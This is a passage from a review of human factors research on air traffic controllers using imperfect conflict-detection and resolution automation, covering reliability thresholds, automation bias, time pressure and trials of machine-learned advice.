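Software that resolves conflicts by itself leaves its user less to do until the software fails. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) studied such failures with 204 students at the University of Western Australia. For half the students, the software found conflicts and resolved them by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students had to work out which pairs would come too close and then act.

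Each student completed three 30-minute sessions, with about eight aircraft in the sector at a time. The software handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and failed on six, two in each session. The display gave no sign of a failure and continued to show that the automation was active. If the student did not step in, the aircraft lost separation.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the six conflicts they resolved. But the students whose software normally resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the ones they caught. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each get more than 3 miles closer in that time. The delay might not matter with ten minutes left to act, but it could use up most of the margin in an urgent conflict.

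The students with highlights probably responded faster because they had practiced judging every pair themselves, including 18 that would pass just outside the separation minimum. But they also made more unnecessary interventions. Neither group did the test sessions without automation, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind of automation was worse than none.

Griffiths and colleagues also paused the simulation every three minutes and asked students to rate their workload, fatigue and trust in the automation from 1 to 10. When a student's workload rating rose one point above that student's average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. For a student with an 80% chance of resolving it, that means a drop to about 70%. The odds fell by a factor of 1.4 when fatigue rose one point, and increased by a factor of 1.36 when trust rose.

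The result for trust is odd because an earlier experiment by the same group suggested the opposite. In 2022, Griffiths and colleagues tested 102 students with the version that resolved conflicts automatically. When their trust rose, students took longer to step in, especially those who already trusted the software more than others did. Fatigue seemed to make students respond faster if they were not very tired, and workload made no difference.

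The 2025 experiment did not reproduce the earlier effects of trust and fatigue in the matching group, and workload, which had not mattered before, now did. Accuracy and response times were about the same in both experiments, so students' overall performance seems fairly stable. The effects of trust and fatigue are not yet a firm basis for software that hands work back to controllers when either reaches a certain level.

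### Is there a minimum reliability?

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how reliable an aid must be to do more good than harm. They collected 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance from 16 studies and scored each by whether the aid made performance significantly better, significantly worse or neither. A line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Below that point, an aid was more likely to hurt than to help. Zhang and colleagues give the threshold as 70–75%.

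Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise with stricter rules on which comparisons to include, which left 34 from 12 studies. They also measured how large each effect was, not only whether it was significant. Their fitted line was

*d* = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

which crosses zero at 65%. The confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, and reliability accounted for only 24% of the variation in the results. An aid that is right half the time falls inside that interval, so the data do not rule out that it would break even.

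The estimate also depends heavily on two of the 12 studies, the only ones that found an aid did any harm. The same research group ran both, with very similar tasks. Without them, the line would have no crossing point. Rein and colleagues count only one of the 12, by Rovira and Parasuraman, as a study of air traffic control. Most participants in the others were not experts in the task they performed.

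This last point probably matters most. A novice who misses many targets can benefit from a mediocre aid, but experienced controllers miss few conflicts, and Rein and colleagues warn that even an aid that is right 80% or 90% of the time could make them perform worse. The break-even formula supports this because it includes the controller's own miss rate. A threshold averaged over students, drivers and baggage screeners doesn't account for that rate.

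A single percentage also describes an aid poorly. Reliability means the share of all cases in which the aid was right, including harmless cases in which it correctly gave no alert. The aid in the earlier example, with 10 conflicts among 1,000 pairs, is 98% reliable, although two-thirds of its alerts are false. Switching it off would raise its reliability to 99%, because it would then be right about all 990 harmless pairs.

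The FAA's own tests had this problem. Engineers took recorded Chicago traffic, shifted some flights in time to create conflicts, and ran the probe on the result. An improved version found 98.9% of the conflicts. Rein and colleagues calculated its reliability as 95% if every harmless pair that came within 30 miles and 5,000 feet counted as a correct decision, and 24% if none did. Whether the software was far above or far below the threshold therefore depended on which harmless pairs were counted. Rein and colleagues recommended asking controllers which pairs were close enough to count.

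Such a threshold may be a poor guide to a particular task, as Zhang and colleagues' own experiment shows. In it, 36 students sorted shapes into two categories, sometimes with advice that was right 82% of the time and sometimes with advice that was right 50% of the time. Students were slower with the worse advice than with none, as the threshold would suggest, but they were not significantly faster with the better advice.

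The analysis also excluded four students who got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the good aid was wrong. Zhang and colleagues took these low scores as a sign that the students were not engaging with the task. But they may have been the students who followed the advice most closely. If so, excluding them would make wrong advice look less harmful than it was.

### Misses compared with false alerts

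Two equally reliable aids can differ in whether they tend to miss conflicts or raise false alerts. A false alert should do less harm because the controller has only one pair of aircraft to check, whereas a missed conflict has to be found among all the pairs in the sector. Controllers in Rovira and Parasuraman's study did benefit more from the aid that gave false alerts.

Other experiments had different results. Rein and colleagues include a 2006 experiment by Dixon and Wickens, in which pilots and students operated simulated drones, and a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, in which students flew a simulated aircraft. The table gives the effect of each aid compared with having none. Negative numbers mean that people did worse with the aid, and pairs of numbers come from different measures of performance.

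| Participants and task | Aid that mostly missed things | Aid that mostly gave false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Certified controllers, air traffic | +0.07 | +0.49 |
| Pilots and students, drones | −0.43 and −0.68 | −0.78 and −0.42 |
| Students, simulated flight | −1.01 and +0.37 | −2.23 and −2.37 |

The third row is the strongest evidence against false alerts, but it comes from an extreme aid that raised an alert on 80% of harmless events, so an alert meant very little. The aid that missed events in the same experiment caught only one in five. The drone results don't clearly favor either kind of aid. Across all the studies, Rein and colleagues found that aids with higher false-alert rates tended to help less, but the trend reversed when they removed four extreme results.

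People can limit the damage from false alerts by ignoring them. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots performed a task resembling flight control while a cockpit display warned them of nearby traffic. As the warnings became less trustworthy, the students obeyed them less and did better at the flying task. This is a sensible use of attention as long as the ignored warnings are false. An experiment that measures only the other task can therefore make false alerts look harmless.

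The FAA simulation shows how hard it is to reduce one kind of error without seeming to increase the other. The older version of the probe put both red and yellow alerts on the radar screen, which some controllers found overwhelming. One had 11 alerts at once, and another said the muted alerts made the tool "totally useless". The improved version showed only red alerts on the radar screen, for pairs of aircraft predicted to pass within 5 miles, and controllers reported no nuisance alerts.

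One controller saw two aircraft on course to pass about 6 miles apart and asked, "How are you two not red?" The controller thought the software had missed the pair, but the probe had shown a yellow alert on the side screen. Several participants later asked for a warning zone outside the legal minimum, but disagreed on whether it should extend to 5.5 miles, 8 miles or somewhere in between. In turbulence or cloud, a controller may well want to act on a pair that the software correctly predicts will stay separated.

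### The first failure

The first-failure effect is the tendency to respond worse to an aid's first error than to later ones. Users have little reason to check the aid until they learn from its first error that it can fail, and perhaps how.

Few of these experiments provide much evidence on how well people catch an error they have no reason to expect. Wickens and Dixon accepted only studies that had told participants the aid was imperfect or let them see it fail in training, and Rein and colleagues applied the same rule, so the threshold of 65% or 70% applies to people who had been warned. Griffiths and colleagues analysed all six failures together, so at most one in six of their observations was a first failure. An average over repeated failures probably overstates how well the same people would catch an unexpected one.

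What people are told about an aid can affect their estimate of its reliability as much as their experience with it. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers that used a simulated warehouse. The researchers told participants that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, but it was 75% reliable for everyone. Those told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those told 90% came closer to the true figure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people tend to expect machines to be perfect, so they judge a machine harshly for each error they see.

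That loss of trust may not make people better at catching the next error. Zhang and colleagues cite another experiment that tracked how people adjusted their trust as an aid's reliability changed. The adjustments did not predict how well people performed or how many failures they identified. A controller may come to distrust an aid in general without knowing when to doubt the absence of an alert.

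Measuring responses to a true first failure takes many participants, because each can experience only one. If four out of eight controllers caught the failure, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 16% to 84%. With 102 participants and the same proportion, it would run from about 40% to 60%. Researchers can recruit 102 students far more easily than 102 controllers, and most avoid needing so many participants by making the aid fail repeatedly.

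### How far the results apply to working controllers

The aids in these experiments missed far more conflicts than real ones do. The software in the Australian study failed on 20% of conflicts, and one of Rovira and Parasuraman's aids missed 33%. In the FAA's engineering tests, the older versions of the probe failed to flag roughly 6% to 8% of conflicts in time, and very few of those were missed outright. Merritt and colleagues describe research in which people caught more of an aid's failures when it failed more often, though they still caught fewer than people working without an aid. Controllers who use a good probe every day may therefore catch a smaller share of its misses than the participants in these experiments did.

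The difference is reversed for false alerts. A quarter of the alerts from Rovira and Parasuraman's other aid were false. For the older versions of the FAA's probe, the share was nearly nine in ten, counting as false every alert for a pair of aircraft that would have stayed legally separated. Controllers may welcome some of those alerts, but an experiment in which three out of four alerts are real is weak evidence of how people respond when most are false.

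Participants differ from working controllers in ways that could bias the results in either direction. The Australian students had only a few hours of training and a simplified task, in which aircraft held their speed and a single command resolved any conflict. Professionals should be better at spotting a conflict unaided, but they also have more to do at the same time. Merritt and colleagues report that high reliability made people's checking worse only when other tasks competed for their attention. Participants in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment had to accept aircraft and hand them over, but not talk to pilots.

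Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers had the right training but worked in an unfamiliar role. Today's controllers give most of the instructions their traffic follows, so they may notice sooner that an aid has missed something. The eight controllers in the FAA simulation did a realistic version of their own job, but they belonged to a national group that advises on the same computer system, and they spent a good deal of time away from live traffic. They probably knew the probe better and had more interest in it than most of their colleagues.

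None of the experiments lasted long enough to show how habits develop. Each student spent 90 minutes with the automation, and each FAA participant spent about ten hours in the test runs. Working controllers use an aid for years, and over that time they may learn which situations it handles badly, or they may slowly stop checking it.

Scripted failures are also simpler than real ones. A researcher who wants an aid to miss a conflict removes one alert. Hunt (2013), in *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude*, identifies uncertain wind forecasts as one outside factor that limits how accurately real software can predict an aircraft's path. A wrong forecast can distort the predictions for many aircraft at once, so a controller may face several errors together, both misses and false alerts.

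The main uncertainty about machine-learned aids is whether users could learn to recognise their errors. In the FAA simulation, another display fault caused some alerts to appear in bright red instead of a muted colour. Controllers soon noticed that many of these alerts concerned aircraft at different altitudes, and learned to disregard them. They could do so because the fault followed a simple pattern. A machine-learned aid's errors may follow no pattern that controllers can see, in which case experience would help much less in catching them.

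## Why wrong advice is hard to catch when time is short

A controller can catch an aid's error only by checking its advice against another source, such as the radar picture or the altitude assigned in an earlier instruction. Checking takes attention, which is scarce in a busy sector, and time the controller may need for another aircraft.

### Where attention goes

Researchers used to study complacency and automation bias as separate problems. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when someone has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for attention with checking the automation. Similarly, in automation bias, a person with a recommendation on the screen tends to look at less of the information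 that could contradict it.

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes the first experiment to show that people miss more faults when they supervise automation while doing other tasks. In the experiment, by Parasuraman and colleagues, non-pilots steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulator while automation monitored the aircraft's systems. They had to step in when the automation missed a fault. Participants who did the monitoring themselves detected more than 70% of faults. The rate fell substantially when the automation did the monitoring and participants also had to steer and manage fuel, but it did not fall when supervising the automation was their only job.

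Trust alone doesn't easily explain that difference, because people with one task had the same automation and as much reason to trust it. They kept checking because they had nothing else to do, whereas controllers almost always have other tasks. Gouraud and colleagues also cite work by Metzger and Parasuraman, among others, which found that people look at the raw information less often when they have automation.

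A person may look at the right information and still follow a wrong recommendation. In experiments with a simulated spacecraft life-support system, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, linked such commission errors to three kinds of behaviour. Some people did not finish checking the recommendation. Some saw readings that contradicted it but discounted them, and others looked at the readings without taking them in. An eye tracker would record the last two groups as having checked.

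### Missed conflicts and wrong recommendations

When an aid misses a conflict, nothing changes on the screen, so the controller has no cue to start checking and does not know which aircraft to look at. With 15 aircraft in the sector, the conflict could be between any of 105 pairs. If the aid instead recommends a bad turn for one aircraft, the controller has to compare that aircraft's new path with only 14 others. Controllers can dismiss aircraft at well-separated levels at a glance instead of checking every pair. This shortens the search in both cases, but the missed conflict should still take far more searching.

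A recommendation that overlooks a third aircraft is moderately hard to catch. The controller knows which aircraft is about to turn, but the display draws attention to the two aircraft in the original conflict and away from the third.

Wrong advice can slow people down even when they reject it. In *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022), participants judged whether aircraft were in conflict, with and without advice. They made more errors with wrong advice than with none. When they reached the right answer despite wrong advice, they took longer than in matching cases without an aid. In the head-on example, an average response to a two-minute alert left 23 seconds to spare, and a controller who correctly overruled the software could lose some of that time.

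### Losing track of the traffic

To recognise an error quickly, controllers need an up-to-date mental picture of where each aircraft is, what it is doing and where it will be in a few minutes. They build much of this picture by searching for conflicts and giving instructions. When software does the searching, they have less reason to keep the picture current. Researchers call the result the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who supervise automation are slow to notice that it has failed and then struggle to take over.

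Gouraud and colleagues describe two studies of controllers who only monitored traffic. Endsley and Rodgers found that controllers were poor at detecting conflicts in recorded traffic. Willems and Truitt found that controllers who monitored passively were slower to answer questions about the traffic and recalled less of it as the number of aircraft rose, so more traffic evidently did not keep them engaged. Both studies exaggerate the problem for today's aids, because a controller with a conflict probe still issues the instructions and so has to think about most of the aircraft.

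Watching for rare events also becomes harder over time. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, cite a study in which people detected 15% fewer targets after 30 minutes of a monotonous task. They also examined vigilance in ten professional controllers who supervised simulated traffic at Munich for 45 minutes. The automation handled nearly everything, and the controllers were to intervene only if aircraft lost separation. A vigilance index based on the brain's electrical activity declined significantly between the start and end of the session.

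The index is a weak guide to whether the controllers would have missed a conflict. Sebastiani and colleagues calibrated it by training a statistical model to distinguish the first five minutes of a 15-minute session from the last five, so it may partly measure how much time has passed. In a separate laboratory test with 13 students, a similar index correlated only weakly (−0.24) with reaction time, accounting for about 6% of the variation.

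Incident reports support the same conclusion as the index. According to Gouraud and colleagues, Mosier and colleagues examined reports to NASA's aviation safety database and found a probable failure of vigilance in 77% of the incidents that involved suspected over-reliance on automation. This evidence is limited because someone who reads that a crew missed a problem may infer that the crew was not paying attention. Casner and Schooler gathered more direct evidence in a simulator by interrupting pilots at set times to ask what they were thinking about. When the pilots had more automation and nothing to do, they thought about unrelated matters instead of planning ahead.

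Loss of vigilance is mainly a danger in quiet periods and competition for attention in busy ones, but the two can combine. If a controller has supervised smooth traffic for 40 minutes and a storm then sends several extra flights into the sector, the controller starts the busy period with an out-of-date picture of the traffic and an aid whose forecasts may have just become less accurate.

### What happens when people have less time

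Time pressure often makes people follow an aid more. Whether this is a mistake depends on how well they would do alone in the time available.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) provide the most detailed evidence in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They showed 129 people pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After the photographs had disappeared and participants had answered, they saw a simulated face-recognition system's answer and could change their own. Participants knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

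Without help, participants got about 68% of pairs right when they had ten seconds and 63% when they had two. With help, they got 80% and 78% right, so the aid made up for more than half of the loss from time pressure. Participants also changed their answers more often in the two-second trials (17.7% of cases) than in the ten-second trials (14.8%). Their first answers were wrong more often under time pressure, so they disagreed with the system more often, which could explain the increase even if they were no more willing to defer.

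Always following the system would have been better still, with 92.3% correct. Participants did worse because they rejected much of its good advice and accepted some of its bad advice. Judging from the paper's figures, they switched about half the time when the system was right and they were wrong, and about 40% of the time when the system was wrong and they were right. They could therefore barely tell good advice from bad. They relied largely on their own confidence. When the system was wrong, they switched in 33% of trials where they had been guessing and 7% of those where they had been sure.

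Hua and colleagues expected people to accept more of the system's errors under time pressure, but they found no significant increase. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44% of its original level with a two-second limit, 45% with a five-second limit and 31% with a ten-second limit. This roughly matches their prediction, and each participant saw only two errors at each limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

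Other experiments also suggest that relying more on an aid can help when the aid is good. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone.

Under time pressure, participants complied with the aid more, and the same summary reports that they then performed as well as the aid or better. Rieger and Manzey studied a simulated medical search task in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*. Hua and colleagues report that time pressure made people in that study less accurate, but that a highly reliable aid reduced the loss of accuracy, even though people searched the images less when they had both the aid and little time.

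A less accurate aid gave no such benefit in a luggage-screening experiment. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds to find a gun or knife in an X-ray image, which they uncovered piece by piece with a mouse. Accuracy was 90.4% with ten seconds and 83.7% with five, and most of the extra errors were missed weapons. Some of those misses may come from the rules, because running out of time counted as answering that the bag was safe. In half the trials, participants first saw advice from an aid that was right 85% of the time, and this slightly lowered their accuracy. People with ten seconds were already more accurate than the aid, so they had little to gain from following it.

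The break-even formula for missed conflicts shows why time pressure has this double effect. In the earlier example, a controller who would miss 2% of conflicts unaided had to catch 60% of the aid's misses to break even, while one who would miss 4% had to catch only 20%. If heavy traffic raises a controller's unaided miss rate from 2% to 4%, the aid becomes more worth having, but it still does harm if the controller has stopped searching and catches only 10% of its misses. This comparison assumes that the aid performs no worse in heavy traffic, which would be optimistic during a storm.

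Task difficulty has a similar effect to time pressure. In the shape-sorting experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the gap in accuracy between trials with right and wrong advice was 8 percentage points for difficult shapes and 4 for easy ones. A second experiment, with 36 more students, mixed the reliable and unreliable aids at random. The reliable aid improved accuracy only on difficult shapes, which were also the only ones where wrong advice clearly did harm. People are therefore most vulnerable to an aid's errors on the tasks where it can help them most.

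These tasks differ from air traffic control in important ways. Half of the face pairs were mismatches and half of the bags contained weapons, whereas very few pairs of aircraft are in conflict. Participants in the face-matching experiment could not look at the photographs again after seeing the advice, but a controller can look back at the radar. Most participants were novices, who have more to gain from following an aid than experienced controllers do.

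### The ENAC malfunction simulation

A simulation at ENAC, the French civil aviation school, was closer to the real job. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 17 of the 20 professional controllers recruited, because technical problems corrupted the rest. Each controller handled an en route sector with more than 15 aircraft on average and up to three conflicts at once.

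The session had three eight-minute phases. In the first, controllers had a full set of automated tools, including a list of approaching conflicts and a solver that slightly changed the speeds of conflicting aircraft. In the second, they had only a display similar to those in use today. In the third, the tools returned with faults. The conflict display showed conflicts that made no sense, and the solver marked some aircraft as dealt with but left the conflict unsolved.

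The solver's fault may be worse than a missed alert, because a controller who sees no alert may still check the pair of aircraft during a normal scan, while a symbol indicating that the software is handling the conflict gives the controller a reason to look elsewhere.

Borghini and colleagues found no significant difference between the three phases on any of their measures, and suggest that controllers try to do their best whatever the situation. Once a minute, the controllers answered an on-screen question about how satisfied they were with the way they were managing the traffic, and the software timed their replies. An expert observer rated each phase, and electrodes recorded brain activity.

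That may be true, but the measures can't show whether the controllers succeeded. The paper doesn't report how many conflicts were missed, how many losses of separation occurred, or how many of the falsely solved conflicts the controllers noticed. Its main performance score is the expert's rating divided by the controller's own rating and then by the response time. If the expert's rating stays at 3 and a controller's self-rating drops from 4 to 2 because the malfunctions are unsettling, the score doubles even though the quality of the work and the response time haven't changed.

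All the controllers also went through the phases in the same order, so practice could have hidden any harm from the malfunctions. Only 16% of the lowest scores came from the malfunction phase, compared with 42% from each of the other two phases. With 17 controllers, the study could also have missed a moderate effect, so the result is poor evidence that controllers cope well with faulty automation.

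### Training with failures and monitoring attention

Experience alone does not seem to solve the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. They also doubted that training or instructions could prevent automation bias.

Training that lets people experience an aid's failures may work better than ordinary practice. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that failures had a stronger effect on how people used an aid than a run of correct advice did. This supports including failures in training, but it does not establish how long the effect lasts or whether controllers would get better at catching a kind of failure they had not seen. Whether they would catch unfamiliar failures matters more for machine-learned aids, because an update could replace the errors users practised on with different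 ones.

Another approach is to monitor the controller and adjust the automation, as in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019). In the Munich simulation by Sebastiani and colleagues, the software checked the controller's vigilance every five minutes and could hand back most of the manual work when vigilance was low. The vigilance index still declined over the 45 minutes, as it had under constant automation. Sebastiani and colleagues were testing the index and did not report whether the decline was smaller with switching, so their results do not show whether switching helped.

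Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, tested a system that added automation when the controller was overloaded, using 12 student controllers at ENAC. The extra tools came on mostly during demanding periods and reduced the students' mental workload. But this also means that the tools appear when the user has the least attention left to check them, so a fair test would include tool failures during those periods.

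A simpler measure is to delay the advice until people have looked for themselves. In two luggage-screening experiments with 4.5 or 9 seconds per image, time pressure reduced accuracy when the advice came first. When the advice came after the person's own inspection, time pressure reduced accuracy only for people working without an aid. Controllers could work this way when a conflict is ten minutes away. After a short-term alert, searching first would take seconds that are needed for the turn.

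## Experiments with aids that recommend a manoeuvre

A resolution aid gives the controller a specific manoeuvre to check, but the controller can still accept a bad one or reject a good one. A controller could avoid the first error by rejecting every recommendation and the second by accepting every one, so an experiment needs both good and bad recommendations to show whether controllers can tell them apart. Several of the main experiments used only advice that was supposed to work, and measured how readily controllers accepted it.

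### A turn that solves one conflict and creates another

Bad advice can look good if the controller judges it only against the conflict it is supposed to solve. Suppose aircraft A, B and C are flying at 35,000 feet and 480 knots. A is heading east and B north, and they will reach the same point in six minutes. C is flying alongside A, 10 miles to the south. If nobody acts, C will stay 10 miles from A and pass 7.1 miles from B, but A and B will lose separation in just over five and a half minutes.

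The aid recommends turning A 10 degrees to the right, so that it passes behind B. As in the head-on example, the turn changes A's path relative to B by half its angle, which here is 5 degrees. The two aircraft start 67.9 miles apart, so they will pass 67.9 × sin 5° = 5.9 miles apart.

However, the turn also brings A closer to C by 8 × sin 10°, or 1.39 miles, every minute. The distance between them shrinks from 10 miles to 5 in 3.6 minutes, so A loses separation with C about two minutes before it would have lost separation with B. By the time A passes behind B, it is 2.4 miles from C.

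An aid that checks all the traffic would normally detect this. But suppose C had been climbing to 37,000 feet, and the controller stopped it at 35,000 without entering the change. The aid still predicts that C will be well above A. Everything on the screen about A and B is correct, and a controller who checks the turn against B will find nothing wrong. C's real altitude is on its radar label, but the controller has no particular reason to read it. The short-term alert uses radar tracks and could still detect the problem, but only in about the last two minutes, and the controller would then have to keep A clear of both B and C.

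### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Researchers have also worried that controllers will reject good advice. One proposed remedy, strategic conformance, is to design an aid to solve conflicts the way its user would.

In MUFASA, a European research project, researchers recorded how sixteen controllers solved a set of conflicts. They then showed the controllers the same conflicts in disguise and presented each controller's own solutions, or in some cases an average of them, as advice from software. Controllers accepted this advice more often than advice that didn't match their own solutions, and responded to it faster. But Westin, Borst and Hilburn report in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015) that controllers still rejected advice based on their own solutions 25% of the time.

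Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, to test possible reasons why controllers reject their own solutions. One was inconsistency. Each solved the same conflict four times, mixed in with other traffic. Eleven always turned an aircraft behind the other or always turned it in front, while three did each twice. Only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Someone whose choices vary this much could easily reject a solution they used a few weeks earlier, but the study did not establish that the less consistent controllers rejected more of their own solutions.

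Another possibility was bias against software. Five experienced controllers received advice that the researchers attributed sometimes to a human controller and sometimes to automation. They accepted 19 of the 20 recommendations, so the label could have made little difference to acceptance. In a questionnaire, they rated the solutions attributed to a human as slightly safer and more like their own. Two controllers admitted accepting advice they disagreed with, and one controller commented that there was "no reason to distrust" the suggestions. The researchers had told all five that the advice would always solve the conflict.

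The experiment with nine trainees tested whether the display affected their acceptance of recommendations. They saw either the safe headings at an aircraft's current speed or a fuller diagram covering all its possible speeds. They found the fuller diagram better for understanding the advice, but accepted the same share of recommendations with both. They accepted 14 of 18 recommendations that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that did not, a difference too small to show that matching mattered.

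So the cause of the 25% is still uncertain. Rejecting these solutions was not necessarily a mistake, because most conflicts have several good solutions. Controllers in the trial by Cardosi and colleagues found a similar share of recommendations unacceptable, but usually for safety reasons. It is therefore impossible to tell from a rejection rate alone whether controllers acted on personal taste or sound judgement.

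### The MAHALO trials

MAHALO, a later European project, used machine learning to generate advice and tested it with working controllers in Italy and Sweden. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) lists 36 participants in its text and 35 in its abstract. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues) has the detailed results. It lists 34 participants and includes data from 32 of them in the analysis, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

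Each controller first solved 36 conflicts without help. Four to six weeks later, the same people supervised software that did the routine work and recommended one turn in each run. They could accept the turn or change it, and those in Sweden could also reject it outright. The advice came in three versions:

- Personal advice matched the controller's own earlier solutions. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model of each person, so they constructed this advice from patterns in the person's solutions.
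- Group advice came from a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers.
- Optimised advice came from software that had learned to avoid losses of separation with as small a detour as possible, without using any controllers' solutions.

The simplest display showed only a line for the recommended heading. A fuller one added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and the fullest also included a short text that explained the solution and stated how far apart the aircraft would pass. Each controller saw every combination of advice and display for two conflicts, one with paths crossing at 68 degrees and the other at 134.

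| Trial and conflict | Usual response to the advice | Agreement with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Accepted optimised advice unchanged; slightly altered personal and group advice | Highest for optimised |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No significant difference | Depended on the combination of advice and display |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Accepted personal advice unchanged; often altered optimised and group advice | Lowest for group |
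| Sweden, 134 degrees | Accepted personal and group advice unchanged; often altered optimised advice | Lowest for optimised |

Response time differed significantly only for the 68-degree conflict in Sweden, where controllers responded faster to personal advice than to group advice. Workload differed only for the 134-degree conflict in Italy. It tended to rise as the advice became less personal, but no two kinds of advice differed significantly in workload.

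The results for optimised advice vary partly because the software aimed for different distances between aircraft in the two countries. In Italy, it aimed for about 7 miles and gave its advice 20 seconds into the run. In Sweden, it aimed for more than 10 miles and gave its advice after more than a minute and a half.

Westin and colleagues divided controllers into two groups by how closely their usual separation matched the distance the software aimed for. The group with the closer match generally responded more favourably. If the researchers compared the groups on all seven measures for every conflict and display, they made 84 comparisons, of which about four would be significant by chance. Eleven were significant, and ten favoured the group with the closer match. Because the measures overlap, this is moderate evidence that controllers' preferred distance affects how they respond.

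Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that personal advice makes an aid more acceptable. The Swedish results mostly support this conclusion. In Italy, controllers preferred the optimised advice for the 68-degree conflict, but they also rated it as more similar to their own solution than the personal advice was. The personal advice had probably failed to match their preferences, so the Italian result is weak evidence against matching advice to the controller.

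Matching an aid more closely to a controller's style could also make bad advice harder to catch. Westin, Borst and Hilburn acknowledge that an aid that copies a controller's style will sometimes copy the controller's errors. If a controller tends to overlook traffic on parallel paths, an aid trained on that person's solutions might recommend turns towards it, and that controller would be the least likely to object. Because the aid shares the controller's habits, the controller could accept its advice often and rarely catch its mistakes.

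Cocchioni and colleagues also recommend giving advice before the controller has decided what to do. This may increase acceptance, but the luggage-screening results support letting people look for themselves first.

Of these trials, MAHALO comes closest to testing machine-learned advice, but the controllers saw the same two conflicts nine times each, and the researchers describe no deliberately unsafe recommendations. The trials therefore provide evidence about whether controllers like learned advice, but very little about whether they would notice when it is wrong.

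### The FAA trial of a resolution aid

*Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain* (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier FAA trial of a different kind of aid, developed by MITRE, with twelve certified controllers. A controller who clicked on an aircraft's altitude or heading saw a menu of possible changes, with the recommended ones ranked. The controllers worked in pairs, a radar controller and an assistant. In different 50-minute runs, the aid was available to neither of them, only to the assistant, or to both. Traffic grew from about a third of the sector's alert limit to 150% of it.

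Controllers rated their workload every two minutes, and the aid made no significant difference to the ratings. It also didn't change how far aircraft flew or how long they spent in the sector. Workload ratings fell faster over the three test days with the aid than without it. Hah and colleagues expected that, with more practice, workload would eventually have fallen below the level without the aid. This is plausible, since all the participants said they had too little training, but the trial didn't last long enough to show it.

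The aid led controllers to act sooner. Without it, they gave the last instruction needed to resolve a conflict built into the traffic an average of 6.4 minutes before the expected loss of separation. This rose to 9.0 minutes when the assistant had the aid and 8.5 minutes when both did. Acting earlier probably improves safety, because it leaves more time to notice and correct a bad manoeuvre.

Controllers' mistakes caused eight losses of separation: four without the aid, three when only the assistant had it and one when both did. These numbers are too small to show that the aid prevented any losses. Two of the three losses in the assistant-only runs also had the same cause, a pilot who answered an instruction meant for an aircraft with a similar call sign.

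The aid had a flaw that the researchers had not planned as a test. It sometimes ranked the wrong altitude first because it ignored the convention that controllers normally put eastbound aircraft at odd thousands of feet and westbound aircraft at even thousands. Hah and colleagues report that controllers chose another altitude whenever this happened. One controller asked for other options 13.5 seconds after opening the menu and sent a different altitude 32 seconds after opening it. Hah and colleagues estimate that correct advice would have saved about 20 seconds. A delay of that length hardly matters with several minutes left, but after a short-term alert it could use up most of the spare time.

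This is encouraging evidence that controllers can reject flawed advice, but the flaw was easy to spot. The controller only had to compare the aircraft's direction with one number, whereas finding C in the example above requires searching the surrounding traffic. Hah and colleagues also had not yet analysed what controllers did with the menu options, so the trial does not show how often controllers caught the flaw.

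Participants also disliked advice to turn an aircraft in front of crossing traffic. Hah and colleagues group their preference for passing behind with other habits that keep aircraft apart if the controller has to look away for a while. Software that ignores this preference could therefore remove a useful protection.

However, the same habit of passing behind would probably make the dangerous right turn in the example more appealing to a controller. Turning A left would take it away from C and still leave 5.9 miles between A and B, but A would pass in front of B.

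Seven of the twelve participants wanted both members of the pair to have the aid, and only one saw no need for it. But several said it was less useful when they were busy, partly because it required too many clicks. One complaint was that "it hurts your scan because you rely on it too much."

### Imperfect advice and a vertical display

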